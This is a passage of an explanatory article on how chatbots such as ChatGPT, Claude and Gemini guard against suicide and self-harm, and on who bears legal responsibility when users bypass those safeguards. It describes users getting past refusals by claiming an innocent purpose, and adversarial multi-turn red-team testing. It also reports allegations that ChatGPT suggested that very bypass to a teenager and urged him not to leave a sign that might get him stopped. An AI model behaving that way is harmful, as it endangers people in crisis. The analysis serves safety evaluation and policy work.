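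Later Claude models had mixed results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models to some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude.ai gives the model before each conversation. In multi-turn tests that went beyond self-harm, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8, though Opus 5's answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. The system prompt also made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better in both single messages and long conversations.

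A system prompt is quick to change, so it is a good way to fix a problem after release. But it protects only the users of the product it is written for, not the users of other companies' apps built on the same model.

### Do simulated users behave like people who evade on purpose?

Most of these tests use invented users, few of whom are trying to defeat the safeguards. Those in the experiment by Peart and colleagues followed a script, so when a chatbot asked how they were, they answered with the next question about the task. The script made the comparison between models fair, but a scripted user can't notice a refusal and try something else.

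AI-simulated users are more flexible. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians wrote ten profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the person disclosed it. A person who discloses little gives the chatbot few clues, as an evasive user does, but an evasive user also wants something the chatbot withholds and adjusts to each refusal.

OpenAI's simulated users come closer, because they are adversarial and respond to the model. OpenAI also calls them realistic, but it hasn't published evidence that they behave like people in crisis. Its tests of resistance to manipulation go further. In the multi-turn version for GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers read the model's answers and change their strategy, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of n attempts. This standard is much stricter than an average over replies, and it suits a user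 who returns night after night. But the attackers are probably far more skilled than most people in distress, and they don't have second thoughts. A model could resist all of them and still respond badly to someone who asks for something dangerous and then admits to being afraid.

The tests are also short. The companion chatbot evaluation used 20 turns because most simulated conversations had stopped developing by about the 15th. Peart and colleagues point out that real conversations can run to thousands of turns over several weeks, and Adam Raine used ChatGPT for at least seven months. A simulated user who runs out of new things to say after 15 turns is a poor stand-in for someone who has months of chat history and whose daily life gives them new reasons to return.

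Measurements of real use can't fill this gap yet. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's self-harm tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic, and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated users in the tests may have been unrealistic, or the live trial may have been too small. OpenAI had warned with GPT-5.1 that such trials have wide error bars because bad responses are so rare. Live data also can't be used to distinguish users who successfully hide their distress from everyone else.

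A better test could combine existing methods. It could give a simulated user both a reason to evade the safeguards and a wish to be stopped, spread the conversation over several chats and simulated weeks, and require the model to withhold dangerous detail every time. The simulated user should sometimes drop the pretense, because a chatbot that has been firm for an hour also has to recognize when the user becomes honest and respond to it. People who have been through a suicidal crisis, and who remember what they hid and why, would be the best judges of whether the simulation is realistic.

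## Protections that do not depend on the user's cooperation

Better tests can show a company where its chatbot's safeguards fail, but some users will still get past a refusal, and other measures then have to protect them. For each measure, it helps to ask who has to act for it to work, whether the user can switch it off, and whether it still helps after the user has got around a refusal.

| Measure | Who has to act? | Can the user switch it off? | Does it help after a bypassed refusal? |
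|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completions | Nobody | No | Partly, if the answer still omits the most dangerous detail |
| Age prediction | Nobody, unless an adult needs to correct a mistake | No, but the system may take a teenager for an adult | Only through the stricter rules it turns on |
| Parental alerts | Parent and teenager link accounts, and the parent responds | Yes, by unlinking or using another account | Yes, if the system notices the danger |
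| Trusted Contact | The user enrolls in advance, and the contact responds | Yes, at any time | Yes, if the system notices the danger |
| Human review | Trained reviewers | No | Yes, if something flags the conversation |
| Crisis banner or button | The user, by making contact | Yes, by ignoring it | Yes, if the user then wants help |
| Ending or pausing a chat | The model, the company or a parent | Often, by opening a new chat | It stops the dangerous answers, along with any support |

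### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to answer a request fully if it judges the request acceptable, and otherwise to refuse. That judgment depends heavily on what the user seems to want, so a false story can change it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused outright when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

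Safe completions, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, shift the judgment from the user's purpose to the content of the answer. In the first stage of training, the model studies examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions in full, gives general guidance without usable instructions when a subject is restricted, and refuses with a reason and some alternatives when it can't safely answer any part. In the second stage, it writes its own answers and receives a score for each:

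reward = helpfulness × safety

Both numbers run from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the rules has a safety score of 0, and a borderline one falls somewhere in between. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering something else that serves the user's well-being. With some invented scores, the formula works like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
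| Full dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| General answer without that detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model therefore learns to give the general answer. A user who gets past the point where an older model would have refused should still not get the most important detail.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear. On plainly malicious prompts, it was about as safe overall but slightly less safe for requests about illicit activity. Its failures were milder. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found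 it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

These results cover illicit activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive personal information, but not self-harm. The benchmark that Stamatis and colleagues used for Ash gives some idea of how the method carries over to self-harm. Claiming an innocent purpose made almost no difference to GPT-5's replies on that topic, which is the method's goal, but about one in eight was harmful with or without the claim. The claim had a larger effect when the benchmark also covered eating disorders and substance use.

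The user's purpose also still matters under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, which requires the model to refuse even general information once a user clearly states an intent to cause harm. If OpenAI applies the same rule to self-harm, a person who admits to being in crisis will get less information than one who hides it, which gives people a reason to hide it. A chatbot can weaken that incentive by withholding the same dangerous details from everyone and offering more help of every other kind to people who admit they are in crisis.

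Other developers are trying to improve on the bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model to explain its refusals and suggest constructive alternatives, without changing which requests count as acceptable. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, which runs a directory of crisis helplines, to make Claude's answers about self-harm more nuanced than a refusal.

### Age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system estimates whether a user is under 18 based on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. If the user is probably under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT automatically limits depictions of self-harm, violent role play and several other kinds of content, and a teenager can't turn these limits off.

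Age detection depends on a correct guess. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults mistaken for teenagers can restore full access with a selfie, though the verification company sometimes asks for an official ID. Some adults resent having to hand over more personal data to correct OpenAI's mistake.

The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, is more dangerous. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested for it in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. Its staff registered test accounts as adults, and none switched to the teenage version over many days, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The system may do better in practice, because a real teenager's account would have months of after-school use that the test accounts lacked, but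 it should not need that history when the user has stated their age.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. But a ban depends on knowing who is under 18, and a year later state attorneys general were still asking for any sale of the company to address age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Google's narrower protections for minors are meant to keep Gemini from acting as a companion or claiming to be human, according to Jones Bell and Richardson's *An update on our mental health work* (2026).

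Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are ineffective measures carried over from social media, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. For self-harm, a company can avoid much of the dispute over age checks by giving adults the strictest protections too. A 15-year-old who passes for an adult would then lose relatively little protection.

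### Parental alerts

An alert to a parent can still work after a refusal has failed, because it depends on signs that the teenager is in danger and not on how the chatbot answered. With ChatGPT, the parent and teenager first have to agree to link their accounts, but then neither has to do anything until a problem arises. If the automated system and a trained reviewer both find signs of serious distress, the parent gets an email, text or push notification that doesn't include the conversation. A teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI said when it launched the feature that the parent would then be notified. The parent isn't notified if the teenager signs in with a different account.

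Outside tests suggest that ChatGPT's parent alerts are unreliable. The Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. It received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system relies more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings.

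The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, ran a smaller test that same October, which Brinsa describes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The group linked four parent accounts to accounts for 13-year-olds in different countries and asked the same 30 questions from each child's account. The British and Irish parents got a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none for at least five days after the test ended. These accounts were also new, so a lack of history can't fully explain the missing alerts.

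The group judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. After researchers kept pressing in the other conversations for up to 20 minutes each, the total reached 98. Those figures don't describe ordinary use, but parents most need an alert when a teenager is persistent. In OpenAI's defense, its reviewers may have recognized some of the conversations as artificial and dismissed them. Parents still can't tell whether getting no alert means nothing happened or the system missed it.

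Meta sends alerts more readily than OpenAI, which says its alerts are for limited, high-risk situations. Since July 2026, parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in four countries have received a warning if their teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). A person reviews every conversation that the system flags, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta will presumably worry more parents needlessly and miss fewer teenagers at risk, though neither company has published figures showing how large either difference is.

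### How Trusted Contact works

Adults have no parent to link to, and lawsuits over chatbots and suicide increasingly concern adults, as heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* notes. OpenAI's answer in May 2026 was Trusted Contact, which works as follows:

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.
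3. Automated systems look for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
4. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this step in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It explains that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

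During a crisis, the alert goes out without any action from the user, but only if they chose the protection earlier, and few people may know they have that choice. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told its reporter or her editor about Trusted Contact. A colleague who set up a new account wasn't told about it, and when she asked in voice mode, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The feature doesn't yet cover voice conversations, and according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it is unavailable in business and school workspaces.

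Low enrollment could keep the feature from reaching most at-risk users, even if every later step works well. Suppose that 10% of at-risk users have enrolled a contact, the system detects half of their crises, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and 60% of contacts respond in time. The feature then reaches 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 2.7%, of the people who need it. Perfect detection would raise this only to 5.4%, but enrolling half of at-risk users would raise it to 13.5%.

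OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That is better than never mentioning it, but the contact still has to accept, which may take too long. Half of the overdose patients interviewed in Oxford had acted within an hour of first thinking about overdosing, so even a review that meets the one-hour target may come too late in the fastest crises. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that companies should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

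### Commitments made in advance

The psychiatric advance directive is an older version of this idea. It is a legal document in which a person, while well, records what treatment they would accept or refuse in a later mental health crisis, and often names someone to speak for them. Like Trusted Contact, it lets people plan, while calmer, for a time when their judgment may be poor. People who have been through such crises seem to want this. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that members of her organization's peer support groups had asked for a contact they could set up "while they were thinking clearly."

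These arrangements differ in how easily a person can back out. In some US states, including Washington, people signing a directive can choose whether they will be able to revoke it while incapacitated. Gamblers who self-exclude likewise agree to a fixed period. A ChatGPT user, however, can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis.

OpenAI has good reasons not to bind its users. It can't assess in person, as a doctor can, whether someone still has the capacity to decide. Someone may also need to remove a contact quickly because a relationship has turned abusive. But OpenAI could let users choose, when they enroll, to have any removal take effect only after a day. The delay would outlast many short crises and apply only to users who had chosen it. Users who faced a threat from their contact could ask the company for an exception.

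Anthropic offers a different kind of advance commitment. Its crisis banner links to a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, in which a person lists their warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. The plan takes about five minutes and works best if the person makes it when they feel steadier, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. It protects privacy better than an alert does, since Koko learns nothing about the person's conversations with Claude. But it is active protection, so the person has to return to the plan in the crisis, and nobody else finds out if they don't.

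### False alarms and human review

Most flags are false alarms when so few users are at risk, as in the earlier example of 100,000 users. The table scales that example up to a million users, with 0.15% at risk and a detector that has 90% sensitivity (the share of at-risk users it flags) and 99% specificity (the share of other users it does not flag).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
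| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

If every flag led straight to a message to a friend or parent, about seven in eight messages would be mistaken.

Reviewers can improve this a good deal. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones. They would then approve 1,215 correct alerts and about 500 mistaken ones, so 71% of the approved alerts would be correct. They would also wrongly dismiss 135 real cases, raising the total missed to 285 of the 1,500.

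The workload is harder to solve. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. At that scale, the same detector would flag over 11 million people a week. If each review took five minutes, the company would need about 27,000 full-time reviewers, but OpenAI describes its team as small. It could review only users who have a contact or a linked parent, but it probably also uses a much stricter detector. A detector with 50% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would flag 750 at-risk users per million and only about 100 others. Nearly nine in ten flags would be right, but half of the people in danger would be missed. A stricter detector like this would be consistent with the outside tests of parental alerts.

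A company can require different levels of evidence for different responses. A crisis banner shown by mistake takes a few seconds of the user's time, and Anthropic writes that it would rather offer support needlessly than miss someone. Messaging a parent requires stronger evidence, and calling the police requires stronger evidence still.

Human reviewers can catch a bad answer after the chatbot has given it, if something flags the conversation. Reviewers at OpenAI also see the surrounding messages, which may reveal a false story that a single message would not. A flag can also come from outside the chat. Anthropic's written protocol on suicide and self-harm provides for reports from users and third parties, so a worried friend can report someone whose messages look harmless.

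### Crisis buttons, pauses and ended chats

Google and Anthropic rely more on offering help than on alerting anyone. When Gemini recognizes a potential suicide crisis, it shows a one-touch option to call, text or chat with a helpline, and the option stays available for the rest of the conversation. A separate detection system triggers Claude's banner. If a user dismisses the banner, it won't appear again for about two hours. Google's button seems better suited to an ambivalent user, because someone who ignores it can still find it half an hour later, even if the chatbot has stopped mentioning help.

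The model's replies can also provide some of this persistence. Common Sense Media (2026) found in March that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. A later audit by Nepal and colleagues seems to conflict with this, because Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal. But the audit tested a newer model without the consumer app's instructions, and that model kept asking about the user's safety.

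Ending the conversation is a much cruder tool. Anthropic has let some Claude models end a chat in rare, extreme cases, as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI models, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being*, and not to protect users. When it announced the feature, Anthropic told Claude not to use it with people who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. That exception is sensible because the user could start another chat at once, and someone who had just confided in the chatbot might take the ending as a rejection. The clinicians who advised Meta helped it train Meta AI not to end such conversations too abruptly.

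Pauses can be useful outside a crisis. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, which may help because its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. Parents can set quiet hours when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs can't use it. OpenAI also warned the Irish parent in the October test that it was temporarily pausing the teenager's account. A pause like that is safest when someone at home knows about it and can support the teenager in the chatbot's place.

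### What these protections cost, and the replies

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. A company has to search intimate conversations for signs of distress, and a stranger has to review some of them. The records may also outlast the company. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Brinsa reports that a newly formed company has bid $10 million for a package that includes users' chats, on condition that a court allows the transfer without asking users for consent again. State attorneys general are trying to stop the sale, which officials say would include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI*).

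This danger comes mainly from storing the chats, which would have been for sale even if nobody had checked them for signs of suicide. A company can delete old conversations and keep only brief safety notes for a limited time. OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see and sends no transcripts to contacts or parents. These limits help, but even one sentence telling a relative that someone has discussed suicide reveals a great deal.

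People may also hide their distress if they know someone else could find out. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, respondents with the most severe conditions were the least willing to have a chatbot escalate a crisis. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact, often because they see themselves as a burden.

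The harm from alerts depends on how many users stop speaking openly because of them. For example, 1,000 at-risk users might speak openly to a chatbot that alerts nobody. If the company adds alerts, 200 of them might start hiding their distress, and the alerts might reach 30% of the other 800, or 240 people. The alerts would then do more good than harm only if reaching one person through a friend is worth more than 0.83 times (200 ÷ 240) as much as keeping one person talking openly. Nobody has measured what share of users would hide their distress or what share the alerts would reach. An opt-in scheme such as Trusted Contact should silence fewer people than a compulsory one, because those who object can decline to enroll, but they may include many of the people in most danger.

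Unwanted emergency intervention can do more direct harm. A police visit may frighten or humiliate someone, lead to a forced hospital stay, or occasionally turn violent. As of August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, although a later OpenAI document allowed it to share information with emergency responders to protect a teenager. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers who seem to be at imminent risk. It already made more than 19,000 such referrals in a year based on Facebook and Instagram posts, but it hasn't said how they turned out.

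The case for Meta's plan is that an unwelcome visit may be the only help available to people who have no contact, won't call a helpline and may die within the hour. But with the detector in the example above, about seven of every eight visits would go to people who were not at risk, so a company would need far better evidence before requesting a visit. It could also do what helpline staff usually do, which is try to work with the person before involving anyone else.

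Stricter safeguards can turn away people with legitimate questions, such as nurses and suicide researchers. Developers seem to have made good progress in reducing these refusals. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of benign requests related to suicide and self-harm, although Anthropic wrote those test requests itself, and real ones may be less clearly benign. Safe completions reduce the problem further by giving a nurse most of an answer instead of none. The age system can still unfairly restrict adults, such as a novelist it mistakes for a teenager.

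Users can move to a less protected model, including one that they run on their own computer, where no company can detect or review what they do. Opening another app takes much less effort than traveling to another bridge when the first has a barrier. Some protections give people little reason to leave, which answers this objection better than the usual reply that other products' weaknesses don't justify weakening this one. A partial answer in a friendly conversation will probably drive away fewer users than a ban, an ended chat or an unexpected call to a parent.

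### Visible and hidden safeguards

Users can evade a safeguard more easily when they can see it. ChatGPT warns users before a conversation goes to reviewers for a possible Trusted Contact alert, and OpenAI promises that neither the review nor the alert will happen without that warning. The warning respects the user's consent, but it also reveals that something they wrote has triggered the system. They could remove the contact during the review, or write more carefully in later conversations. An ambivalent user might instead feel relieved, or reach out to the contact before OpenAI does.

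Hidden safeguards are harder to work around. A user may not notice that ChatGPT has moved a sensitive conversation to a different model, left a detail out of an answer, or taken account of a safety summary from an earlier chat. But people can't object to a safeguard they don't know about or correct its mistakes. If users later discover the hidden safeguards, they may also stop trusting the visible ones.

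A company can settle part of this by telling users that a safeguard exists without revealing exactly what triggers it. A chatbot's maker could explain at sign-up that it looks for signs of danger, who might hear about them and how to challenge a mistake. OpenAI already handles age prediction in roughly this way. It describes the signals only in general terms, but users can check their settings to see whether the extra protections apply to them. The amount of notice should also depend on what the safeguard does. Withholding a dangerous detail from everyone needs little more than a published policy, but telling a friend or relative about a user's suicidal thoughts is a serious disclosure, and an adult user should normally have agreed to it beforehand.

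## Who is responsible when the user bypassed the protection

If a teenager lies to a chatbot to get a dangerous answer, or an adult removes a Trusted Contact, and harm follows, the company can say that it offered protection and the user chose to go without it. OpenAI made a version of this argument in court after Adam Raine's death. It has four premises:

1. Warning: the company told the user about the danger and the rules.
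2. Knowledge: the user knew about the safeguard and meant to get past it.
3. Voluntariness: the user freely chose to do so.
4. Release: a person who knowingly and voluntarily bypasses a safeguard releases its maker from responsibility for the harm that follows.

The argument that users are responsible for harm when they bypass a protection works well in ordinary cases. A man who reads the warning on his table saw and then takes the guard off to save time is mostly to blame if he loses a finger. The argument is weaker for the people a chatbot's safeguards are mainly meant to protect.

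| Premise | Adult in a calm state | Adult in crisis | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually true | Often true, but the warning may not deter | Often true only on paper |
| Knowledge | Usually true | Often true | True of some safeguards, such as an age limit |
| Voluntariness | Usually true of the bypass, but not always of the later harm | Doubtful | Weak when the risk is death |
| Release | Sometimes true | Seldom true | Hardly ever true |

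### Warning and knowledge

A calm adult can use a warning to decide whether to take a risk. But a warning works by naming an outcome the reader wants to avoid, so it may not deter someone who is seeking that outcome. Most of the Oxford overdose patients who had noticed the warning on the pack said it made no difference. A ban on self-harm in a chatbot's terms of use is weaker still, because few people read the terms and a child may not understand them.

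Users can also be wrong about which safeguards they have. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, alleges that ChatGPT told a man who later died by suicide that it would alert the authorities if he described specific, imminent plans, but did not alert them. If that is true, he could not make an informed choice about this protection because it didn't exist.

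The same complaint alleges that children under 13 can register for ChatGPT with a false date of birth. It also alleges that the free version did not check age at all, in which case a child using it did not bypass any age check.

### Voluntariness

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, not for the adult's own good. He excluded children from this principle. In one of his examples, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, is delirious, or is in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty."

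That exception would cover many suicidal crises. Mill's reason for pulling the man back applies less well to them, since a suicidal person may want to die, at least for the moment. It applies better if part of the person wants someone to step in.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the exception into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under his "soft paternalism," others may interfere with a person's dangerous choice if the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for a short time to find out whether it is. Voluntariness comes in degrees. Coercion, manipulation and ignorance reduce it, and so do temporary conditions such as deep depression, intoxication or exhaustion. Feinberg also holds that the more serious and permanent the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it, with the highest standard for death.

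Even a fully voluntary bypass doesn't show that the later harm was voluntary. A calm adult who lies to a chatbot normally does so voluntarily. But suppose a novelist gets a dangerous detail for a book and uses it in a crisis six months later. The novelist chose to get the detail for the book, but was in a different state of mind when using it to cause harm.

Adults in crisis differ in how voluntary their choices are. People with serious depression still sign leases and choose their doctors, and it would be insulting to treat everything they say as a symptom. Some may have thought about dying for years. But a decision made within an hour and in great distress, as many of the Oxford patients' decisions were, is much less voluntary than Feinberg would require. He also allows brief interference while others find out how voluntary a choice is, so a company that cannot tell can withhold the dangerous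 detail and keep talking with the user.

The chatbot may have made the choice less voluntary. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Raine wrote about wanting to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If so, he was asking for an obstacle, and the company can hardly argue that he chose freely when its own product helped distort his choice.

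Hardly anyone would treat a teenager's lie to a chatbot as consent to the risk of death, even though a child can break a rule voluntarily and a 16-year-old understands much more than an 8-year-old. Even Mill, who strongly defended adults' liberty, thought that others must protect the young from their own actions.

Mill and Feinberg mainly asked when others may interfere, which is a different question from who is responsible for the harm afterward. Someone who thinks adults have a right to end their lives can still hold that a chatbot's maker has no duty to help them do it. Withholding information also uses no force, so it needs much less justification than pulling a man off a bridge.

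### Release

The maker may share responsibility even if the user was warned, knew about the safeguard and acted freely, because one person's fault does not cancel another's. American law has long recognized this for children who trespass. A landowner who knows that children are likely to come in, and leaves something there that could kill them, may be liable if the children are too young to recognize the danger and the landowner did not take reasonable care.

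A chatbot also differs from a saw in that it writes every reply after the bypass, while the company's other safeguards keep running. A user who lies to get past a refusal hasn't stopped a reviewer from reading the messages that the classifier flagged. If nobody reads them, the company can't blame that on the lie. It makes more sense to assign responsibility for each safeguard separately than to let one bypass excuse every later failure.

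### Foreseeable misuse in product liability

Product liability law has dealt with similar arguments for decades, mostly about machines. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the law in its Restatements, which many courts follow. Under its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks and failing to use that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

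Some foreseeable risks arise from misuse. The Restatement treats misuse and alteration as relevant to whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how much blame the user should bear. But some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the maker has no duty to design against it. The Restatement also says that a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

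New York's highest court has ruled both for and against manufacturers in cases about disabled safety devices. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-molding machine had a safety gate that kept workers' hands away from the mold. An employer cut a hole in the gate to suit its production, and a 17-year-old worker was badly hurt when his hand went through it. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even if it could have foreseen the change, because the machine had been safe when sold. It said that manufacturers have no duty to build safety features that nobody can circumvent.

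In *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), by contrast, the court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer of a machine for digging post holes. A 16-year-old had lost an arm in the machine after the plastic shield over a rotating part wore out and her stepfather removed what was left. The court reasoned that the jury could find the design defective because the shield didn't survive normal use. The same court had let a claim proceed in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable.

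The useful distinction is between a sound safeguard that someone breaks and one that fails or comes off in normal use. A chatbot whose safeguards fail only after weeks of expert attack is like the gate in *Robinson*, while one whose safeguards fail after a single sentence about an innocent purpose is more like the forklift. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which are a normal way to use a chatbot, and this resembles the worn shield in *Hoover*. The comparison isn't exact, because someone other than the injured person had altered the machine in both *Robinson* and *Hoover*, while the chatbot's user is usually also the person harmed.

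Under the standard jury instructions in California, where the Raines sued, a manufacturer that relies on misuse as a complete defense must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Misuse that doesn't meet this standard can still reduce the damages through comparative fault, in which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility.

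These rules apply only if a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the death of a 14-year-old proceed against the maker of Character.AI, but only where the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so there was no verdict.

### Suicide as a break in causation

Even if a product was defective, the family must show that the defect caused the death. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. The two main exceptions were that a defendant could be liable if it caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, or if it had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital or jail might, and failed in that duty.

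The British case *Reeves v. Commissioner of Police* (1999) illustrates the second exception. A prisoner whom police knew to be at risk died by suicide in his cell after officers failed to take a simple precaution. A doctor had found no sign of mental illness, and the police argued that the prisoner's free choice had broken the chain of causation. The House of Lords ruled that his act could not excuse the police, because they had a duty to guard against exactly that act. But it also held the prisoner partly responsible and cut the damages by half.

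In *Reeves*, the court rejected the premise that a person's deliberate act releases the defendant from responsibility, even for an adult it accepted was of sound mind. It would make little sense to require a safeguard against deliberate self-harm and then excuse every failure because the self-harm was deliberate. A family suing a chatbot's maker would have difficulty showing that the company had a duty to provide such a safeguard. The police had locked the prisoner up and controlled his surroundings, whereas a chatbot user can close the app.

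OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to the pastors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. But the pastors were accused of doing too little to get him help, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death. A company has a weaker case for avoiding responsibility for what its product did than for help it failed to give. OpenAI's knowledge may matter too, because its systems had flagged hundreds of Raine's messages.

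### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the company said their son's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, in whole or in part. That wording covers both a complete defense and a reduction in damages.

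OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, bypassing its protections, or using it under 18 without a parent's consent. It also said that Raine had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company cited the more than 100 referrals to help in his chat history.

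The claim that Raine's use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's terms. They forbid users to bypass safeguards or use the product for self-harm, so the company had foreseen that some users would try to do both. OpenAI can reply that knowing some users will evade a safeguard is different from being able to stop them with reasonable measures. This is the better defense, but it depends on how good the safeguards were, not on what Raine did wrong.

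OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by someone else. This law is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The defense is difficult for OpenAI because its own model wrote ChatGPT's replies. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on another case, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law might not protect text generated by AI. If the defense succeeded, it would apply whether or not the user had bypassed the safeguards.

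Raine's family argues in its complaint that his death was the predictable result of design choices, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The complaint cites more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine that OpenAI's monitoring flagged, and 1,275 by ChatGPT. These counts are weak evidence on their own, because some of ChatGPT's mentions must have been in messages urging him to get help. The family amended the complaint in October 2025 to add an allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened its instructions to the model about suicide in the year before he died.

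The family also disputes where the bypass came from. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in August 2025 that Raine got around some refusals by giving a false purpose, and that he got the idea from ChatGPT's replies, which indicated that it could provide the information for that purpose. If a court accepts this, the knowledge premise becomes much weaker. Raine may have known the purpose was false, but the replies had presented it as an acceptable way to continue. OpenAI would also find it very difficult to argue that the bypass was unforeseeable if its own model had suggested it.

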